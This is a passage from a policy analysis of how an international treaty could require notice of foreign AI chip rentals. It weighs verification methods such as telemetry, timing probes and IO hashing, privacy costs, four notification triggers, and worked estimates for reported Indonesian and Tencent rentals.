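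A state that checks a foreign provider has no such advantage, because the provider controls every source of evidence. The provider could lie to protect a valued customer or because its own government told it to. Heim and colleagues see a particular risk where the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, since both benefit from a false report. They suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections in these cases.

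Rahman and Tajdari say that their method would need three protections against such a provider:

- The monitoring software must read the chip's measurements by a route that the operator can't alter.
- The chip must sign the readings, with safeguards against someone replaying an old recording from a permitted job.
- The machine must prove that it is running the agreed monitoring software and classifier.

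Current chips fall short of this. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and whoever controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters. A dishonest provider could therefore send ordinary readings while the chips did something else.

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that is harder to fake. A verifier sends the chip puzzles at unpredictable times and measures how long the answers take. The answers arrive late if the chip is busy with other work. In one experiment on an older Nvidia chip, running a language model on the same chip increased the delay, and a larger model increased it more. In another test, the verifier stores random data in the chip's fast memory and asks questions that require reading it. The answers take longer if the operator has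 moved the data elsewhere to make room for another job.

These tests can show how busy a chip is and whether its memory is free, even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host. But the verifier can't tell from a chip being busy whether the chip is training a model. The method might work better for a rule that certain chips must stay idle than for a rule about what busy chips may do.

The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested is another answer, since the inspector owns it and the operator can't change its readings in software. However, somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering, which the researchers expect would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

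Proposals for verification between states do assume that kind of access. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the measures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues (2025) with those of Scher and Thiergart. Both sets include resident inspectors, surprise inspections, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements taken on and around the chips. They also include cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and rerunning declared jobs to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart add limits on the hardware, such as slower connections between chips. Neither set relies on providers to verify their customers' identities, which makes sense if the provider is under suspicion.

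Koopmanschap and Barten think that a combination of these measures is technically enough to stop violations at a monitored site, because inspectors can have the power cut if they are still unsure. They don't assess whether states would agree to it. Requiring foreign inspectors in every data centre would be asking a great deal of states for a duty merely to give notice of rentals.

Checking after the event might be less intrusive. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data centre to record a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a particular hash and send it to a secure facility for checking. The operator couldn't substitute an innocent file, because its hash wouldn't match the recorded one.

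The auditor could then rerun a random sample of the declared inference and check that the outputs match exactly. This takes little computing power. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that daily checks on a service the size of OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, would need about three server processors, or around 275 under pessimistic assumptions. The check confirms that the declared model produced the declared answers. Finding undeclared work also requires knowing what the chips were used for the rest of the time.

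Future chips might record how much computation they perform. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a protected processor beside each chip that attaches to every result a receipt stating how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total for a finished model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer could hide earlier computation by importing its results as ordinary data. The system would therefore also have to log incoming data, including answers that another provider's chips generated.

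### The privacy objection

Customers may object that this is surveillance of lawful business. A company's training schedule could reveal when it plans to release a product, and the size of its cluster could reveal how much it is spending.

Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine readings contain no model weights, training data, settings or program code. The classifier uses only the physical effects of the computation, such as heat and power. This answers the most serious form of the objection, that a provider would have to read customers' files to report their workloads.

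Records without content can still reveal a lot. Jiang and colleagues explain that customers keep private how they divide up their training jobs, then show how to recover this information from a minute of switch records. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which measurements of a chip's physical signals revealed a model's structure and even its weights. Encrypted requests to a hosted model can also leak information. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), traffic patterns identified which task a team of agents was working on about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

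How much the data reveals depends on its level of detail as well as its type. Nine readings a second reveal much less than 10 million measurements of current. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that a verifier could work with far fewer measurements. When they reduced the rate to about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. A treaty could specify the lowest rate that works, require the provider to delete the raw readings after a short time, and allow only the classifier's result to leave the building.

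Some customers will want stronger protection from the provider itself. Many recent chips offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the operating system can't read this area's memory, and debugging counters don't work inside it. A provider that offers this may lose some of its more detailed measurements, but it still has billing records, network records and power readings.

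The same technology could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues give the example of proving that a training run did not use a particular dataset. A customer might also prove that its chips ran only inference, which would let it avoid the classifier and its false alarms. Nobody had fully tested such proofs on working services when Heim and colleagues wrote.

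None of these protections hides the result. A provider that tells another government that a named company has started training on 5,000 chips has disclosed a valuable commercial secret, even if it never read the company's files. The parties would have to protect that information by limiting what the notice contains and who may read it.

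## Choosing which workloads must be notified

A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, but often has to estimate or ask what the customer does with them. A treaty can require notification based on the chips, their use, or both. The four triggers below cover the main options. To make them comparable, the sample wording uses 12 million TPP from the American rule of November 2026 and 10^24 FLOP from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A Party is a state that has joined the treaty, and the Secretariat is the body that receives notices.

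**All capacity above a size**

> A Party shall notify the Secretariat before a provider on its territory lets a foreign customer use AI chips with a combined TPP above 12,000,000. This duty applies regardless of what the customer does with the chips or how many companies are between the provider and the customer.

**Training above a FLOP total**

> A Party shall notify the Secretariat before a foreign customer uses chips on its territory for training that will exceed 10^24 FLOP in any twelve months. Training includes producing outputs that the customer uses to update a model. The total covers all the customer's runs, including failed ones.

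**All capacity except listed uses**

> The first duty applies, except to chips that the customer declares it will use only for (a) recommender systems, (b) weather forecasting and other physical simulation, or (c) answering requests from the general public. A declaration lapses after six months.

**The customer's degree of control**

> (a) If the customer can run its own software on the chips, the Party shall give notice of each rental above 12,000,000 TPP. (b) If the provider runs training for the customer, the Party shall report the total FLOP for each customer country every three months. (c) If the customer receives only a model's outputs, the Party has no duty [or shall report the total tokens for each country and model every three months].

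### Two reported rentals

Both rentals came before the American rule of November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the Indonesian one in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of that investigation, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, INF Tech develops AI for finance and health and uses chips operated by a company in Jakarta. PC Gamer, citing the same investigation, reports that the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the hardware. It paid around $100 million for 32 of Nvidia's GB200 racks after securing INF Tech as a client. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, according to SoftBank (2025), which makes 2,304 in total.

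The Tencent rental is better documented, though the provider, the Tokyo-listed company Datasection, doesn't name Tencent in its own announcements. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announces a three-year, $406 million contract at a data centre in Osaka with 5,000 B200s, and describes the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, identified the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. It put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion, for "a significant portion" of 15,000 Blackwell chips. Datasection had neither confirmed nor denied the name by May 2026, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

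Two-thirds of the 15,000 chips were meant for Australia, though Tan's description of them all as B200s from a Japanese provider could suggest that they are all in Japan. Datasection's *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025) covers 10,000 chips for a data centre in Sydney and says that the client asked for B300s instead of B200s. After the swap, Datasection raised the three-year value of the Sydney contract from $800 million to $891 million (*Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order*, 2025). The original Sydney figure and the Osaka contract add up to $1.206 billion, which fits the newspaper's total.

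The cloud provider Verda lists the same peak speed for the B200 and the B300, 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation:

- INF Tech: 2,300 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP per day, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 56 days.
- Tencent: 15,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP per day, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 86 days.

INF Tech might need about 50 days rather than 56, because the GB200 version of the chip can draw more power and has about 11% higher peak performance. Tencent would probably need more than 86 days, because that estimate assumes that it has all 15,000 chips and that Osaka and Sydney work as a single cluster, although they are thousands of kilometres apart.

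| Chips | Million TPP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,300 in Jakarta | 83 | 5.6 days | 56 days | 18 months |
| Tencent, 5,000 in Osaka | 180 | 2.6 days | 26 days | 257 days |
| Tencent, 10,000 in Sydney | 360 | 1.3 days | 13 days | 129 days |
| Tencent, both sites as one | 540 | 21 hours | 8.6 days | 86 days |

The Osaka contract works out to $3.09 per chip-hour. At that price, using 2,300 chips for 56 days would cost about $9.5 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford.

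Tan judged that INF Tech's chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude fewer than it would need to train new ones". Tan is right about fine-tuning, since these chips could supply the computing for the whole INTELLECT-3 project in about six days.

Whether the second half is right depends on what counts as a frontier model. INF Tech's cluster could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which European law requires notification, in less than two months. For 10^26 FLOP, Heim and Egan calculated in 2023 that a developer would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days. INF Tech's chips are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, so they fall short by a factor of nine. For 10^27 FLOP they fall short by two orders of magnitude, and the run would take 15 years.

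Tan is probably right that INF Tech's rental is too small to compete with the largest developers of 2026, whose clusters can have over 100,000 chips. But no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2023, so INF Tech could train a model within a factor of ten of that year's largest in about two months. Tan suggests that American officials could examine licence applications only for clusters big enough to train frontier-scale models. If a treaty used the same threshold for notification, the other parties might never learn of a rental like INF Tech's.

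### What each trigger asks of providers and customers

| | All capacity | Training | Capacity except listed uses | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Any large rental, including inference | Large training runs that somebody declares or detects | Large rentals for unlisted uses | Large raw rentals by name, managed jobs as totals |
| What the provider must know | Customer, chips and dates | Also the workload and its FLOP | Also the purpose of each group of chips | Customer, chips, dates and type of service |
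| Reward for mislabelling the work | None | No notice | No notice | None, but relabelling the service can avoid a named notice |
| Burden | One notice per large contract | Few notices, but constant checking | Fewer notices, but renewals and checks | One notice per large contract, plus quarterly totals |
| Secrets exposed | Size and timing of the cluster | When and how much a company trains | What the company does with its chips | Size and timing of raw clusters |

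Under the training trigger, a customer can avoid the duty by labelling its training run as inference, and the provider may be unable to disprove the label. Heim and Egan say that stated purposes are hard to verify, partly because some providers sell services designed to keep themselves from seeing a customer's work. Telemetry helps, but even the best classifier missed more than half of the disguised LoRA jobs in its hardest test.

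A capacity trigger removes customers' reason to lie about their workloads, but they can still hide who they are. Tan mentions shell companies that hide the real owner, private networks that mask a customer's address, and training runs spread over several data centres. Heim and Egan propose that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let providers identify shared customers without revealing their full customer lists to each other.

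Under a treaty, the Secretariat could add up a customer's rentals across providers if it also received a short confidential notice whenever a rental reached 6 million TPP, or about 380 H100s. A customer renting 700 H100s from each of two providers would then appear in two notices. To rent as much as INF Tech without triggering any notice, a customer would need to split the order at least 14 ways.

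A host could evade the degree-of-control trigger by putting a thin layer of software over raw chips and calling the result managed fine-tuning. Tinker already gives customers much of the control they would have over raw chips. The definition should therefore depend on what the customer can do, whatever the contract calls the service. Managed jobs above 10^24 FLOP should also need their own notice, which the provider can easily prepare from its job records.

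A capacity notice should add little burden, because it mostly contains information the provider's sales department already has. When Heim and Egan wrote, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has set its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota, so some providers already have to sort customers by nationality.

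Finding the real customer is harder. Tan expects American rules to leave most of the vetting to providers and raise their costs, which might push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. A treaty that imposed the same duty on providers using Chinese chips would give those data centres less reason to switch.

Datasection has already published the number and model of its chips, their locations, and the price and length of the contracts. A capacity notice from Datasection would therefore reveal only one more important fact, the customer's name. A training notice would also reveal when the customer was building a new model.

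Quarterly totals can reveal how much a single customer buys. According to w.media, nearly all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue in the year to March 2026 came from one end customer through one intermediary. A total for Datasection's sales to that customer's country would describe that one company's purchases. The Secretariat could combine countries in any published table until each figure covered at least five customers, and keep the detailed figures confidential.

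### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a classifier flags the reference cluster as training a model when it is serving a chatbot. Under a ban, the provider has to stop the customer and loses about $1.1 million in rent per month, at $2 per chip-hour. The customer may lose more than that when its service goes down. Under a notification duty, the provider spends perhaps $5,000 of staff time on an unnecessary report, and the customer's service keeps running.

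The difference affects how reliable an alarm has to be. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm and B the benefit of acting on a correct one. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is correct exceeds:

- C ÷ (C + B)

If stopping a forbidden training run is worth $1 million, a ban requires more than 52% of the classifier's alarms to be correct. A notice only warns people, so if we assume it is worth a tenth as much, only about 5% of the alarms need to be correct. When 200 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were training, about 40% of the alarms were correct. Under these assumptions, the classifier is reliable enough for notices but not for bans.

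The dollar values are invented, and two things could narrow the gap. Disclosing a trade secret is permanent, whereas a provider can restore a service it wrongly stopped. A notice can also lead to restrictions later, particularly if a rival government treats it as evidence of a secret weapons project.

Capacity notices avoid some of this trouble, because a statement such as "this company has rented 2,300 chips" can be proved from the bill and implies no wrongdoing. A notice that the company is probably training might be wrong. If notices include a classifier's result at all, they should label it as an estimate and give the classifier's error rate for whole jobs.

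### Notice of a change of use

Customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned computing capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan. A description of the work that was honest at signing could be badly out of date by the third year. The parties could add a change-of-use notice to any of the four triggers, but it would cover different changes:

- **All capacity:** a new customer or subtenant, more or faster chips, or a longer lease. A change of workload would not count.
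- **Training:** a switch from any other work to training.
- **Listed uses:** a switch from an exempt use to any other.
- **Degree of control:** a customer gaining more control, for example by moving from an API to its own rented machines.

A single notice at signing would have given the wrong chips and the wrong start date for Datasection's Sydney contract. Before operations began, the contract switched from B200s to B300s, and the start slipped from March to July 2026. The two chips have the same 16-bit speed, so the switch would not affect an estimate of training in that format. But Verda lists the B300 at 14 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 9 × 10^15 for the B200. If the treaty uses each chip's highest TPP across all number formats, the switch raises the contract's total from 360 million to 560 million TPP.

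Under the training trigger, notice has to come before a cluster switches to training, because INF Tech's cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in under six days and Tencent's two sites, working together, could reach it in less than one.

Reporting every switch between workloads would be impractical, however. Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is assembling over $2.5 billion worth of Blackwell systems through a Singaporean provider. ByteDance wants them for both AI research and serving customers worldwide, and could reasonably move chips between these uses several times a day.

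Two simple exemptions for small changes would leave large gaps. If the treaty ignored switches of less than a quarter of the chips, INF Tech could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 22 days. If it ignored switches of less than a week, Tencent could do 7 × 10^24 FLOP in six days. A better limit combines chips and time:

> The customer shall tell the provider before moving chips to an undeclared use if all the chips moved to such uses in the same 30 days could together perform 10^24 FLOP at peak speed. The provider shall inform the Party at once.

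INF Tech would reach this limit in 54 hours using all its chips, and the reference cluster would reach it in 15 days. Agents that run small training experiments would rarely reach it, which makes it possible to obey the duty in good faith. A customer as large as Tencent would reach the limit in about eight hours, so it would do better to declare mixed use from the start. Under the training trigger, the parties would have to treat mixed use as training unless the customer could prove how it had divided the chips.

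### Whether to exempt inference

One argument for an exemption is that it would keep civilian users out of the notifications. A translation company or a hospital that rents foreign chips to run a finished model seems a poor target for a security treaty. Some customers might also avoid foreign chips if they expected a rival government to receive their names.

States with few chips have to run much of their AI on foreign hardware, so they also object that a duty to report foreign rentals would expose their public services in a way it would not expose those of the United States or China. A ministry in a chip-rich state could run the same model at home without appearing in a rental notice.

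The number of reports also matters. *Beyond Training* contrasts training customers, who are usually large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, with API customers, whose programs send huge numbers of small requests. Identity checks designed for the first group are hard to apply to the second. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run.

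The last of these objections is a good reason to exempt ordinary API access, but a size threshold resolves it for raw capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Even if foreign customers rented all of them in lots just above 12 million TPP, there would be about 27,000 contracts for H100s or 60,000 for B200s. The true number must be much lower, since owners use many of the chips themselves and some customers rent far larger lots.

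The threshold also helps small states. The reference cluster, just below 12 million TPP, can handle 88 billion tokens a day with a model like DeepSeek-V3. A country of 10 million people could use 8,800 tokens per person per day without triggering a notice, but a country of 100 million could use only 880, so large states with few chips would still have a fair complaint. The parties could address this by making chip owners declare their own domestic capacity too, which a treaty that counts national totals would require anyway.

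The stronger reply is that exempting inference from notification would also exempt large numbers of research agents and foreign inference that frees a developer's own chips for training. It would exempt answers generated for reinforcement learning unless the customer disclosed their purpose, and it would give customers a reason to label training as inference.

On balance, inference should probably be exempt from notification when the provider runs the model and serves many customers from shared chips, but not when the customer controls a large cluster. The parties could still adopt a public-service exemption for raw capacity, but customers would probably try to use it for workloads it wasn't meant to cover.

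### Five contracts under the four triggers

The two reported rentals join three invented contracts:

- **Managed fine-tuning.** A foreign bank has a provider tune an open model with 70 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, using shared chips. The job takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 billion = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the bank downloads the result.
- **Large API customer.** A foreign software company uses 100 billion tokens a day. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that is 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day. At 10% utilisation it would keep about 870 H100s busy, or nearly 14 million TPP.
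- **Agent fleet.** A foreign company rents 1,516 H100s, twice the reference cluster, and runs an open-weight model as roughly 5,800 agents. The chips total 24 million TPP.

| Contract | All capacity | Training | Capacity except listed uses | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,300 chips | Notify | Notify if training will exceed 10^24 FLOP | Notify | Notify |
| Tencent, 15,000 chips | Notify | Unknown, as the use is not public | Notify unless Tencent declares a listed use | Notify |
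| Managed fine-tuning | No notice | No notice | No notice | Include in the quarterly total |
| Large API customer | No notice, unless a share of shared chips counts | No notice, unless the customer trains on the answers | No notice if it serves the public | Exempt, or include in the token total |
| Agent fleet | Notify | No notice | Notify | Notify |

The triggers differ most on the agent fleet. Three of them require a notice, but the training trigger does not, even though the customer might be getting a great deal of research done. Adding inference to the listed uses would mean that the third trigger doesn't require a notice either.

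Whether the use-based triggers apply depends heavily on the customer. Tencent runs a cloud business, social media and online games, so it could plausibly use the chips for recommendations, public chatbots, training or all three. INF Tech's reported use is training, so its result is clearer, but it still depends on the threshold. If the parties raised the threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, INF Tech would have to give notice only if it expected to train for at least about 56 full days in a year.

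On paper, the Osaka rental might not be international, because Datasection sells the capacity through NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company with only ¥10 million in capital. A rule based only on the first contract would treat the rental as a sale between two Japanese companies, which is why the sample wording applies "however many companies stand between provider and customer". The Sydney chips add a third country, because the machines are in Australia while the company that owns them and deals with the intermediary is in Japan. Australia would have to give the notice under the sample wording, but Japan might find it easier to identify the customer. The treaty could require the provider to inform both governments and make one of them responsible for the notice, so that the Secretariat doesn't count the chips twice.

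The customer may not be the final user. A cloud company can divide 15,000 chips among thousands of its own clients. The parties could treat the cloud company as the customer and require a further notice only when it passes more than 12 million TPP on to someone else.

The bank's job is too small to need a named notice under any trigger, but a managed reinforcement learning job of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would need one under the training trigger. The two capacity triggers would not cover this larger job if it ran on shared chips. The degree-of-control trigger would count it only as part of a national total, unless the parties added the separate notice for large managed jobs.

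The API customer uses as much compute as a notifiable rental provides, but on chips it shares with other customers. The treaty should specify whether the customer's share of those chips counts as capacity. Excluding all API use is simpler, and a quarterly token total for each country would at least show whether its use was growing quickly.

### Matching the trigger to the treaty's aim

If the aim is to keep national totals accurate, the parties need to be notified of **all capacity above a set size**, without exemptions for any workload, because a user whose chips recommend videos today could switch them to another workload next month. The parties would also need regional totals for smaller rentals, which might otherwise add up to a large error.

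The training trigger gives states early warning of powerful new models only where customers are honest about their workloads or inspectors can check them. Most states would do better to require notice of all large capacity and make the customer declare its intended use in the notice. A customer that planned to train secretly would still have to report the chips, and a false declaration would give the other parties a specific claim to challenge. The change-of-use clause would keep the declaration current.

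**Capacity except listed uses** suits a treaty between states that trade heavily and mostly trust each other. They can exempt businesses they agree are harmless and revise the list as they learn. Rivals would probably argue about every item on it, and each new exemption would give someone another way to mislabel a workload to avoid notification.

The **degree-of-control trigger** fits a treaty about what foreign customers can do independently of their provider, whether they train models or run agents. Requiring parties to report API volume as well would also cover capability that customers use but don't control. The extra work is worthwhile if the parties fear large-scale automated research or intelligence analysis, but harder to justify if they are worried only about new models.

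None of the four triggers works for distillation through an API, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch thousands of ordinary customers.
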